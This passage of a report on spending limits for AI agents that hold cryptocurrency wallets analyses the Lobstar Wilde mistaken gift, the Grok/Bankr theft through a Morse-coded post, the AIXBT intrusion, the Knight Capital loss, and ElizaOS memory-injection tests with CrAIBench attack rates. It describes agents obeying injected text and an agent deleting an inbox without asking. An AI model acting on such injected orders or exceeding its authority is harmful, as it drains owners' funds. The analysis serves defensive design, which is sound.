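which is a fraction x/(x + q) of their quoted value. The recipient got about 16% of $250,000. A single pool would give that result if it held about 10 million tokens and $48,000 in SOL, and nobody could have taken more than $48,000 out of it by selling LOBSTAR. The real market was less simple, since this formula predicts a deeper fall in the price than HodlFM reports.

The quoted value of the 52.4 million tokens was also very unstable. They were worth about $11,000 at CoinMarketCap's lowest price, on 20 February, and about $804,000 at its highest, three days later. By June they were worth about $17,000.

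The loss is best measured at $40,000, because the agent could not have sold the tokens for much more at that moment either. Pash had paid for almost none of them, and the transfer did not include the SOL he had put in the wallet. By the end of the weekend, trading fees had helped raise the wallet's value above $300,000. The outcome was lucky, because nothing in the agent's permissions would have stopped it from giving away the SOL as well.

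### Which limits would have stopped the transfer

Lobstar Wilde gave money to strangers, so an allowlist of recipients was impractical and the protection had to come from limits on the amount. A policy layer can enforce such limits without working out what the agent intended. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) distinguish objective rules, which software can verify, from subjective ones, which need interpretation. Their system checks recorded actions against objective rules, including payment caps, and compensates users for violations. On three benchmarks it detected violations in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, and many of the misses depended on information that the agents had not recorded in a structured form. A token transfer doesn't have this problem because the transaction has separate fields for the token, amount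 and recipient. A policy layer can therefore apply the same kind of rule before signing, as some commercial agent wallets do with spending caps.

The table applies five limits to the transfer at the quoted price of about $0.0048 per token, which makes the intended $300 gift about 63,000 tokens.

| Limit | Example | Most LOBSTAR the agent could send | Would it stop the transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
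| Cap in SOL only | 5 SOL a day | The whole balance | No |
| Dollar cap with a price feed | $500 a day | About 105,000 tokens | Yes, if the feed has a reasonable price |
| Share of the balance | 1% of each token a day | About 524,000 tokens, worth $2,500 | Yes, but it allows eight times the intended gift |
| Per-token allowance | 100,000 LOBSTAR a day | 100,000 tokens, worth about $480 | Yes |
| Owner's approval | For gifts above $500 | About 105,000 tokens without approval | Yes, if the owner notices the error |

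The cap in SOL fails because a transfer of LOBSTAR moves no SOL apart from a small network fee, so the policy layer would count the gift as roughly zero. An owner might easily set a cap only in SOL, since that was the only asset in the wallet when Pash funded it. To prevent this, the policy layer has to refuse transfers of any token without its own limit.

A dollar cap covers every token that has a price, so it would have blocked this transfer despite LOBSTAR's uncertain value. Even after the recipient's sale, when HodlFM valued the entire supply at around $600,000, the agent's balance would have been worth about $31,000, far above a $500 cap.

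However, a new token may have no price, and a policy layer that treats a missing price as zero would approve any quantity. An old price is also dangerous. At the low of 20 February, a $500 cap would have allowed 2.4 million tokens, worth about $11,000 two days later. The policy layer must also read the token's decimals directly from the ledger. If Branch is right, a policy layer that repeated the agent's error would have valued the gift at $250 and approved it.

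A cap set as a share of the token balance needs no price, but it works poorly for this agent. Before the strangers' gift, the agent bought LOBSTAR only to give it away, so it would have needed to send nearly all it held, and a 1% limit would have blocked those gifts. After the strangers' gift, the same limit would have been too loose. Basing the share on the value of the whole wallet creates another weakness. An attacker could deposit a worthless token with an inflated quoted price, and 1% of the apparent total might then exceed the value of all the SOL in the wallet.

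A per-token allowance is a fixed quantity, so neither deposits nor false prices can enlarge it, but its dollar value changes with the market. An allowance of 100,000 LOBSTAR was worth $21 at the low of 20 February and about $1,500 at the high of 23 February. Refusing any transfer that exceeds either the allowance or a dollar cap gives better protection than one limit alone, because the allowance still restricts the quantity if the price feed is too low, and the cap restricts the value if the market price rises. The beggar had asked Pash's agent for SOL, so an even simpler option was to forbid token gifts and allow up to 5 SOL a day.

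Requiring approval for large gifts would probably have worked too, as Pash was in contact with the agent that day and would have had reason to question a $250,000 gift. But the policy layer has to write the approval request from the transaction itself, because a request written by the agent might describe a gift of about $300, which Pash could reasonably approve. A threshold set in SOL would also fail for the same reason as the cap in SOL.

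There is some evidence that human approval helps OpenClaw agents in other situations. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* cites a test in which they resisted 17% of attacks without human approval and between 19% and 92% with it. The wide range suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the conditions, and the test covered attacks, not honest errors. The approval rule also has to be kept outside the model's memory. The same survey describes an agent that deleted a user's entire inbox without asking, after OpenClaw dropped a safety instruction while compressing its context. Pash's instruction to make no mistakes could not be enforced either.

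### Strangers' deposits and small wallets

Pash trusted the agent with $50,000. Two days later it could also give away tokens quoted at $250,000, although he had not changed any of its permissions. Anyone can send tokens to a public blockchain address without the owner's consent, so if an agent can spend whatever its wallet holds, each deposit increases the amount it can give away. A fixed spending cap still limits the loss, but a cap based on the balance rises with each deposit.

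The deposit also contributed to the error. If the wallet had held no LOBSTAR before the purchase, the balance afterwards would have equalled the amount bought, and the agent's shortcut would have given the right answer. Pash could have tested the agent many times with an empty wallet without discovering the fault.

An owner can deal with unexpected deposits in two ways. The policy layer can give every unlisted token an allowance of zero, so that new tokens stay in the wallet until the owner decides what to do with them. Alternatively, software that the agent doesn't control can regularly move everything above a set balance to a wallet under the owner key. The second method also covers deposits of assets the agent already uses, such as trading fees in SOL.

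Keeping the balance low is especially useful if the agent's private keys leak. In February 2026 another agent, Owockibot, exposed its own keys. This was a more serious security failure than Lobstar Wilde's, because a thief with the keys could bypass any off-chain policy layer. The loss was about $2,100 because the wallet held little. A small balance limits losses even without a price feed or a working policy layer, but only while it stays small. If strangers had sent Owockibot's wallet 5% of a popular token, anyone with the exposed keys could have taken that too.

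## The Grok and Bankr wallet: public text accepted as a payment order

On 4 May 2026, a stranger used a public post on X to take 3 billion DRB tokens, worth about $155,000 to $200,000, from a wallet assigned to Grok, xAI's chatbot on the platform. The stranger did not need a private key or the login to Grok's account. The software carried out the order exactly, but the order came from somebody with no claim on the money. Lobstar Wilde, by contrast, was making the kind of gift it was meant to make and got the amount wrong.

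### A wallet for every X account

Bankr runs a trading agent that takes orders in ordinary language, including from posts on X that tag its account, @bankrbot. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the agent, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. This is reasonable for a person, who decides what to post and has a password to keep others out.

Grok's account received a wallet in the same way. Peaster's *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (2025) describes how it was funded. On 7 March 2025 a user asked Grok to name a token, and Grok suggested DRB, short for DebtReliefBot. The user launched the token through Bankr, and Grok's wallet began to collect trading fees as the token's creator. Later that day, another user prompted Grok into handing over about 4 ETH of those fees. Bankr announced that it would stop responding to Grok, but the wallet soon collected at least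 another $600,000 in fees.

Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said nobody at xAI administered the wallet, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. The wallet therefore held a large sum with no active owner to set limits, review transfers or move the money somewhere safer.

### How the order reached the wallet

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructs the theft from posts on X and the transaction record. The attacker tagged Grok in a post containing Morse code. Grok reportedly replied in public with the decoded text, which tagged @bankrbot and asked it to send tokens. Bankr's agent treated the reply as an instruction from the wallet's controller and sent 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker's address on Base, a secondary network built on Ethereum.

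Bankr treated Grok's ordinary public output as a command, so Grok needed no payment tool of its own. The exact wording of the attacker's post is unknown because the attacker deleted it before CryptoSlate could examine it. Morse code may have helped the instruction get past a filter, but nobody has shown that it was necessary.

The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them. About 80% of the value was returned. CryptoRank's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain*, a summary of findings by the security firm SlowMist, gives a range of 80% to 88%, returned in ether and the stablecoin USDC. If 20% of the $174,000 was not returned, the loss was about $35,000.

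Some accounts describe the unreturned part as an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding a security flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, calls the whole episode theft. It says the attacker offered to return 80% only after community members obtained his personal details. If so, the recovery depended on identifying the attacker, which a wallet owner cannot count on.

### A permission that a stranger may have supplied

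According to BeInCrypto, the attacker prepared the theft by sending Grok's wallet a Bankr Club membership NFT (non-fungible token, a unique digital token), which activated the agent's full transfer functions. CryptoSlate also reports that the NFT widened the wallet's transfer rights, but says the wallet already held it before the attack. The public ledger should show who sent the NFT and when, though neither article identifies the transaction.

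There is also little evidence of what the NFT did. An April 2026 copy of Bankr's developer guidance, *Safety & Access Control*, mentions only one benefit of membership, a limit of 1,000 messages a day instead of 100. By June, Bankr was denying free users access to the agent by default and describing the original NFTs as collectibles that confer no membership. If free users already lacked access in May and the NFTs still conferred membership, the NFT could have given the wallet access to the agent.

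If the NFT did widen the wallet's rights, the design was flawed because it let someone other than the owner change the agent's permissions. An NFT can arrive without the owner's consent, as did the tokens that strangers sent to Lobstar Wilde, so its presence in a wallet does not show that the owner wanted the added permissions. Those tokens only increased the amount that Lobstar Wilde could give away, while this NFT may have allowed new kinds of actions.

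An owner-only rule would keep any new right inactive until the owner accepted it. This would have blocked the rights granted by the NFT the attacker sent, or by an older NFT that nobody had accepted. It would have made no difference if the wallet could already send large transfers without the NFT.

The owner has to accept new rights through a channel the agent cannot write to. If Bankr had allowed Grok's account to accept them by posting, the attacker could have set Grok a second puzzle whose solution was "I accept". A separate login for xAI staff would have avoided this. With nobody at xAI administering the wallet, the new right would have stayed inactive.

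The other limits would have worked here only if they did not depend on membership. A cap on the whole wallet still holds after an upgrade, but if the cap rises with the membership tier, whoever supplies the NFT can raise it. That person can also get around a recipient allowlist or a confirmation step if members can skip it.

### The confused deputy

Grok answers strangers on X, so they determine much of what it writes, sometimes word for word. Bankr's agent could correctly establish that Grok's account had posted the order, but the account name didn't identify the person who wanted the payment.

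Computer scientists call this a confused deputy problem. The deputy is a program with authority its users lack, and it is confused when it uses that authority for someone who has no right to it. In the standard example, a compiler on a shared computer may write to a billing file, where it records what each customer owes. Customers may not touch that file, but they may name the file that receives the compiler's output. If a customer enters the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrites the bills. The operating system allows this because it checks only whether the compiler may write to the file, not whether the customer may.

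The attacker was in the customer's position. He had no right to spend from Grok's wallet, but he could supply words for an account that had that right. Grok was the first deputy, and it published his words under that account. Bankr's agent was the second. It could get transactions signed for many wallets, and it used that ability on Grok's wallet because the words appeared under the account's name.

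Bankr has stressed that it does not hold the wallet's keys, but its agent could still have a transfer signed and sent. The wallet was therefore within the agent's effective authority, as Parkinson and colleagues use the term.

The classic remedy is to make each request carry its own authority. In the compiler example, the customer would hand over access to a file he is allowed to write to, instead of just the file's name. For a wallet, the owner could issue a grant to pay up to $50 a day to three named addresses until the end of the month. The policy layer would then refuse any order outside the grant, whoever wrote the text. A post could still trigger a payment, but only one the owner had already permitted.

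Such a grant includes a recipient allowlist, which would have blocked the theft because nobody had approved the attacker's address. Requiring confirmation in Bankr's own app would also have worked, because Grok could not write there. Confirmation by a reply on X would have repeated the mistake of accepting public text as authorisation. A transfer cap would still have let Grok's posts authorise payments, but it would have limited the amount transferred.

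CryptoSlate also suggests controls on Grok's side, such as checking decoded text before publishing it and removing anything that looks like a command. These would be much harder to get right. xAI would have to recognise the command format of every bot that reads X, including bots it has never heard of. Grok would also have to refuse harmless requests to quote or translate a sentence that resembles an order. An attacker could also easily keep trying until one attempt got through.

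SlowMist's diagnosis, as CryptoRank summarises it, is that Bankr turned a model's output directly into transfers without verifying identity or intent.

### Optional controls that did not cover the route

Bankr had some security settings before the theft, but the two main reports disagree about which ones. BeInCrypto says Bankr afterwards introduced lists of permitted internet addresses, restricted API keys and a switch that disables orders from X replies. CryptoSlate says 0xDeployer pointed users to these as existing controls. A copy of Bankr's developer instructions from 1 May, before the theft, supports CryptoSlate on the first two. It describes read-only keys and keys restricted to chosen internet addresses or recipients. It is unclear when the switch for X replies was added.

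These restrictions apply to individual API keys, which a customer's own software uses to reach Bankr. The order to move Grok's tokens arrived through a post on X, apparently without any such key. An owner who had restricted every key might therefore still have left the route through X open. This is a failure of complete mediation, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that a system must check every access.

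Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* (August 2026 copy) also describes wallet-wide settings that apply to every route. Bankr may have introduced them after the theft. The table shows what each setting would have done on 4 May, assuming the order used no API key.

| Control | What it covers | Default | Effect on the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | One API key | Off in the April guidance, on for new keys by 1 May | None |
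| Permitted internet addresses | One API key | All allowed | None |
| Recipient allowlist | One API key | Optional | None |
| Recipient allowlist | Whole wallet | Off | Blocks it, if somebody has switched the list on |
| Limits of $500 per transaction and per rolling 24 hours | Whole wallet | On | Blocks it |
| Pause | Whole wallet | Off | Blocks it, along with all other transactions |

At that day's price, $500 was worth about 8.6 million DRB, or 0.3% of what the attacker took. He could have sent a smaller order each day, but at $500 a day, taking $174,000 would have required 348 days. If the owner had revoked access after three days, the loss would have been at most $2,000.

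Defaults matter most for a wallet that nobody looks after. The wallet-wide allowlist would have protected Grok's tokens only if someone had switched it on, and there was no one to do that. The $500 limits apply without any action from the owner. Users change them on Bankr's website, which is sound as long as a post or chat message cannot change them too.

By 2 May, the security company Blockaid had also announced real-time checks on Bankr's transactions and tokens. It is not known whether these checks covered the transfer, but a screening service would probably not have flagged it, because it was a plain transfer of a genuine token to an ordinary address.

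### A safeguard lost in a rewrite

An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored all replies from Grok. 0xDeployer said the developers had hard-coded this block to stop one language model from passing malicious instructions to another, and that they had left it out of the agent's latest rewrite. It was probably the block Bankr announced after the theft of 4 ETH in March 2025. If the block had still been in place, the transfer would have failed with or without the membership NFT. Bankr has since added a stricter block.

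A missing safeguard is easy to overlook because everything else still works. Users don't complain when the agent starts accepting commands from an account it used to ignore, as they would if a swap failed. A regression test, which repeats a known attack after each change to the software, would probably have exposed the missing safeguard.

The block was part of the agent's code, so replacing the code removed it. A rule in a separate policy layer would have survived, as long as the new agent still had to send its transactions through that layer.

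Even when it worked, the block covered only one account. Bankr gives a wallet to any X account that interacts with it, so another chatbot's operator could have the same problem if the chatbot's account isn't on the list. A safer default would be to ignore orders in any account's replies until the account's owner enables them, which applies the allowlist principle to who can send orders.

Blocking Grok's replies also doesn't limit the loss if the block fails. An allowlist, a cap or a confirmation step outside X would have added a second barrier. So would a rule that only the owner can grant new permissions, if the NFT was necessary for the transfer. After the first theft, Bankr blocked that route but left the money in the wallet, so the potential loss grew with every fee payment.

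### Fourteen more wallets

Later in May, thieves drained 14 other Bankr wallets. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026) estimates the loss at at least $170,000 and reports that Bankr halted the affected systems and promised full compensation. The article describes the wallets as internal, but Yu Xian, a co-founder of SlowMist, wrote on 20 May that they belonged to users.

Yu Xian's post attributes the thefts to social engineering that exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr's agent. He took this explanation from a reply by @bankrbot, a weak source because Bankr's AI agent answers users from that account. If the reply was automatic, the model may have repeated what people had written about the theft of 4 May. The two events are easy to confuse because the sums were similar, and The Merkle also seems to mix them up, since its account of the second includes the Morse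 code from the first.

The explanation also fits poorly with Bankr's description of its system, in which a post controls the wallet of the account that published it. A reply from Grok should have been able to move Grok's tokens but not the contents of 14 other wallets, unless there was a further flaw that nobody has described. *The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the security auditor QuillAudits, instead lists Bankr among the month's losses to compromised keys. A stolen credential that could obtain signatures for many wallets would be a simpler explanation. The cause remains uncertain because no known post-mortem from Bankr settles it.

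The right limits depend on which explanation is correct. If the orders passed through Bankr's own checks, a cap of $500 per wallet would have limited the first day's loss to $7,000 across all 14 wallets, whereas the thieves took an average of about $12,000 from each. If the thieves had the keys and could sign transactions outside Bankr, its off-chain caps would not have stopped them, just as limits on an agent would not have stopped the Step Finance theft.

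### AIXBT and the control dashboard

In an earlier case, the attacker reportedly gave orders through the operator's own controls. On 18 March 2025, AIXBT, an AI agent that publishes commentary on cryptocurrency markets, lost about 55 ETH, then worth roughly $100,000. Its maintainer, known as 0rxbt, said an intruder had gained access to the agent's dashboard and its "simulation wallet", according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), an AI-generated database entry, adds that malicious prompts then triggered the transfer. The team paused the dashboard and moved to new keys.

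PointGuard AI's *AI Trading Bot Manipulated Into Six-Figure Loss* says instead that attackers manipulated the agent through repeated outside inputs, without breaching any system. PointGuard AI sells monitoring for such behaviour. Its account does not identify any of the inputs, and it dates the attack to 19 March, the day after The Block reported the loss. 0rxbt's explanation is more credible, although 0rxbt is an interested party and The Block did not rule out a scam.

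If 0rxbt is right, better resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented the loss. Such resistance mostly means following the operator's instructions and ignoring instructions in text from strangers. The intruder was writing in the operator's place, so a model that perfectly distinguished the two would still have obeyed. Stronger protection for the dashboard login might have kept the intruder out.

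Limits on the wallet would have helped even after the break-in, if the dashboard could not change them. An allowlist would have blocked a transfer to the intruder's address, and a cap of 1 ETH a day would have reduced the first day's loss from about $100,000 to about $1,800. A confirmation step would have needed a separate device or key, because the intruder could have pressed any button on the dashboard.

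## Knight Capital and the rule requiring limits before each trade

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million through a software error that lasted about 45 minutes. Knight was using conventional automated trading without a language model, and nobody attacked the firm. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already required brokers to check orders automatically before sending them. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains why Knight's checks failed, in far more detail than anyone has published about the cryptocurrency losses. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

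### How 212 orders became four million trades

Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, received "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other venues. Power Peg, an old function in the router, used a counter to stop once a parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

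In 2012 Knight wrote new router code so that it could take part in an upcoming New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders. The code was meant to replace older code called Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

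On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router.

The router turned 212 parent orders into over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had a short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own. It eventually lost about 7% of the two positions combined. Knight's own trading had moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the volume.

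On average, each parent order led to about 19,000 trades of roughly 100 shares each. A size limit on individual orders would therefore probably have stopped very few of them.

### Why the existing limits failed

Most of Knight's checks for erroneous orders were in the systems that received and managed customers' orders before they reached the router. The 212 orders were genuine, so they passed those checks. The error arose inside the router, and no control compared the orders leaving it with those that had entered.

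The router had a price limit that stopped it from buying at more than 9.5% above the best offer, or selling at more than 9.5% below the best bid, as quoted when the parent order arrived. But the limit did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, including the 212 orders. Even if it had, it would have been weak protection because it did not restrict quantity. A 9.5% loss on $6.65 billion of positions is about $630 million, more than Knight lost. A slippage limit on a trading agent has the same weakness unless the agent also has a turnover limit.

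Some trading groups had position limits, but these did not count orders that the market had not yet filled. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the 33 Account, which held, among other things, trades that its systems could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order. The surplus trades of 1 August went into this account. At a steady pace, the positions would have grown by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit within the first second. The router kept trading because the limit was not connected to the software that sent orders.

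Even a much looser limit would have reduced the loss if it had been enforced. At the same pace, a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, and a 7% loss on that amount is $7 million.

### Unread e-mails and a repair that made things worse

The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m., about an hour and a half before the market opened, when Knight's system began sending 97 automated e-mails to a group of staff. The e-mails referred to the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". They were triggered by a separate set of orders, for trading before the official opening, but the cause was the same faulty installation. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

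When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in the 33 Account. Their main monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, and it raised no automatic alerts. It also did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. Heavy trading delayed the tool and made its reports inaccurate. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where the new ones came from.

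Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

When a trading agent malfunctions after an update, its owner should first revoke its authority to trade, because this stops its trades whatever the cause. The owner might naturally want to restore the previous model or prompt, but that only helps if the update caused the problem.

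Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly generated live quotes from test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Bankr's response to the first theft from Grok's wallet was similarly narrow.

### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, had applied since July 2011, with some parts following that November. It covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a trading venue that is not an exchange), including when they give customers access through their own connection (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010). The SEC (2013) described the Knight case as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire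 an independent consultant to review its controls.

The rule's central requirement is a limit on total exposure. A broker must set a capital threshold for itself and a credit threshold for each customer, and its systems must block orders that would exceed them. The thresholds apply in aggregate, so thousands of small orders count together. Knight had no firm-wide threshold that could block an order, and its monitoring tool could only show the damage afterwards.

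The broker must also block erroneous orders, including those whose price or size is outside set limits, individually or over a short period, and those that appear to be duplicates. The SEC found that Knight needed this check immediately before orders left the router, because the router created the child orders. For the same reason, a treasury's policy layer should check the finished transaction just before signing. A check on the agent's stated plan would miss any error made while building the transaction.

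Another part of the rule gives the broker direct and exclusive control of the limits. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the industry body that oversees American brokers, recommends that firms regularly verify that they still have this control when customers trade through their connection. According to the National Law Review, SEC staff described a narrow exception in 2014: a broker may hand specific regulatory controls to a customer that is itself a broker-dealer, if that customer is better placed to apply them and is not trading for its own account. The SEC did not accuse Knight of breaching this part of the rule. A trading agent is in the customer's position, so it should have no say over its own limits.

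Finally, the broker must keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's initial assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply. The SEC concluded that this was an unintentional drafting error that he had not noticed.

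### The kill function and pre-trade limits in RTS 6

The EU's counterpart is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, usually called RTS 6. It applies to investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading and specifies the controls they need in more detail than the American rule does.

RTS 6 requires a firm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the venues it uses. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, adds that a single decision by the firm should be enough. But cancelling orders cannot reverse trades that have already happened, and it would not have stopped Knight's router from creating new orders. RTS 6 therefore also requires the firm to have a way to shut down the algorithm itself. To stop a treasury agent, its owner needs to revoke the delegated key, cancel any open orders,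 and withdraw any approvals the agent has granted.

Before an order reaches the market, the firm must check it against a price collar, which blocks orders priced outside a set range, and against limits on value and volume. The firm must also limit the number of messages it sends to each market. Every order counts towards these limits as soon as the firm sends it, which avoids the gap in Knight's position limits. The control best suited to a loop like Power Peg is the execution throttle, which RTS 6 also requires. It disables the trading system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

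Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. At Knight's average pace, positions would have grown by about $12 million in that time. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must do the monitoring.

RTS 6 allows exceptions only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify each one, and a designated person must authorise it. A treasury could treat unusual payments the same way, so that one large invoice does not lead to a permanently higher cap.

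| Purpose | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 | Equivalent for a treasury agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit total exposure | Capital and credit thresholds | Market and credit risk limits | One rolling cap across all assets and keys |
| Catch a bad order | Price and size checks | Price collars, maximum value and volume | Slippage limit and cap per transaction |
| Catch repetition | Checks over short periods and for duplicates | Message limits and execution throttles | Maximum number of transactions before the owner must re-enable the agent |
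| Restrict what is traded | Checks for compliance with regulations | Blocks on instruments the trader may not trade | Allowlist of assets and contracts |
| Stop in an emergency | General duty to manage risk | Kill function and shutdown arrangements | Revocation of keys, open orders and approvals |
| Check the controls | Yearly review and chief executive's certificate | Yearly self-assessment and validation | Yearly tests, repeated after every change to the agent |

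### What regulators said about AI in 2025 and 2026

In its December 2025 report, FINRA reminded brokers that its rules apply whatever technology they use. It warned that AI agents "may act beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority" and suggested that firms consider how to restrict an agent's actions, how to record them, and where a person should be involved. These suggestions create no new requirements, and the passage on agents proposes no particular limit on orders. FINRA was evidently still gathering information after the report, since a senior official, Greg Ruppert, invited firms to explain how they were approaching agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*.

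ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) acknowledges that RTS 6 does not specifically address AI, then explains how the existing duties apply. Firms should take account of trading signals from AI, including generative AI, when they set pre-trade limits. They must retest an algorithm after a material change, and ESMA suggests treating retraining, or a switch to a different outside provider, as a possible trigger. They should also watch for small adjustments that together amount to an untested material change. A firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains fully responsible for compliance.

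Some of this guidance addresses failures much like Knight's. ESMA expects firms to check the cumulative value or volume of child orders against the parent order, expressly to prevent loops. It also distinguishes soft blocks, which warn a trader and can be overridden, from hard blocks, which cannot be overridden. A trader should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting an order into smaller ones. Having a person authorise each order does not exempt a firm, because the trading still counts as algorithmic if an algorithm chose the order's price, quantity or timing.

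ESMA recommends coding hard blocks into the algorithm where possible, which works for conventional software but suits language-model agents poorly. An instruction in a model's prompt cannot be enforced, and Bankr lost a hard-coded block when it rewrote its agent. ESMA's guidance for firms that give clients direct electronic access to a market suits these agents better. Such a firm must apply its own limits, separate from the client's, and only the firm may change its limits.

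The EU's AI Act adds little for now. ESMA notes that the Act does not currently list AI-based algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, although the list is subject to yearly review.

The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and its requirements for a kill function and pre-trade limits were still in UK law in February 2026. These requirements cover algorithmic trading in general, so they should also apply when a UK investment firm uses a language model to choose its orders.

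### How far the comparison holds

Knight's case supports automatic limits on an agent's total trading, enforced outside the trading software. Such limits do not depend on anyone understanding the fault in time. A treasury agent also needs a tight cap on each transaction, because a single transaction can do more harm to a treasury than it did at Knight. Knight's losses built up over millions of trades, whereas Lobstar Wilde gave away its whole token balance in one transfer.

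Knight could also recover most of its money, because it received shares or cash in each trade and could unwind its positions. It lost about 7% of their value, whereas an agent that sends the same amount to a stranger can lose all of it. Stock exchanges can also cancel some clearly erroneous trades, usually because the price was far out of line, but a blockchain has no operator with that power. Cancellation is an unreliable safeguard even on an exchange, since Knight still lost over $460 million.

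A check for duplicate orders could have caught Knight's accidental loop, but an attacker who controls an agent can vary the amounts and recipients to avoid such a check. A cap on the total would still apply. Testing is also less conclusive for an agent. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the missing counter, but a language model may pass a test and later respond differently to the same situation.

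The two cases also differ in supervision, since the SEC could investigate Knight, penalise it and publish the causes of its loss. Nobody has published a comparable account of the Step Finance theft, so other owners have less to learn from. Supervision did not prevent Knight's loss, however, because the firm had wrongly concluded that it complied.

Many cryptocurrency wallets fall outside both sets of rules. The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* applies to brokers and dealers, and defines market access as access to trading in securities on an exchange or alternative trading system. Someone who swaps tokens from their own wallet through a smart contract uses no broker, and many tokens are not securities. RTS 6 applies to investment firms trading financial instruments. Neither rule would probably cover a personal wallet like Lobstar Wilde's, so its owner would have to adopt similar limits voluntarily.

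When an agent trades shares through an American broker, the broker must check its orders like anyone else's, and the broker's terms for agent accounts may add further limits. But the SEC wrote the rule to protect brokers, other market participants and the financial system. A customer's credit threshold can be high enough for an agent to lose the entire account without breaching it, so the owner still needs a separate, lower cap.

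## Experiments on whether agents restrain themselves

Unlike Knight's router, a language model can be told to be careful, so an owner may hope that such an instruction can replace an enforced limit. Writing a few sentences in a prompt would take less work than writing policy rules for every kind of transaction. Several groups have tested how well agents restrain themselves, mostly with simulated wallets and tools.

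### False memories in ElizaOS

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. In early 2025 its agents together managed more than $25 million. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) gave an ElizaOS agent an X account and an Ethereum wallet, then asked it in a reply on X for 0.001 ETH. The agent paid, first on a test network where tokens have no value and then on the main network with real money. ElizaOS hides private keys from the model, but this did not prevent the payment because the software that holds the key signs any transfer the model requests.

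The researchers then marked all text from X as data and told the model not to follow instructions inside it. This stopped the attack until the wallet's owner made a genuine transfer through another channel. After that, no version of the defence they tried worked, because the genuine transfer was now in the agent's history and the attacker's request looked similar to it.

This led the researchers to try memory injection, which puts the malicious text in the agent's stored history rather than in its current input. An attacker with access to the memory database can write to it directly, but an ordinary message may also work. The researchers sent the agent a Discord message containing an invented conversation that ended with a harmless question. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When a user later asked on X for a transfer, the agent sent the tokens to the attackers'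 address on the test network. The user's request was genuine, so a filter checking it would have found nothing malicious.

An allowlist of recipients would have blocked every one of these transfers, since none of the owners had approved the attackers' addresses.

### How often the attacks succeeded

Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated blockchain tasks, to measure how often attacks on agents succeed. Its main test has 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks, covering basic transfers, trading, and voting in online organisations that run on smart contracts. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's goal, such as changing a recipient, a token or a vote, so not every success is a stolen payment.

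The researchers tested four models with three system prompts, which are the standing instructions a model receives before each task. One was a default, one warned about harmful instructions, and one required the user's confirmation before any transaction. All three marked retrieved text as data. The table pools the results for two of the models.

| Model and system prompt | Prompt injections that succeeded | Memory injections that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
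|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 74% | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4o, security warning | 29% | 77% | 90% |
| GPT-4o, confirmation | 5% | 48% | 19% |
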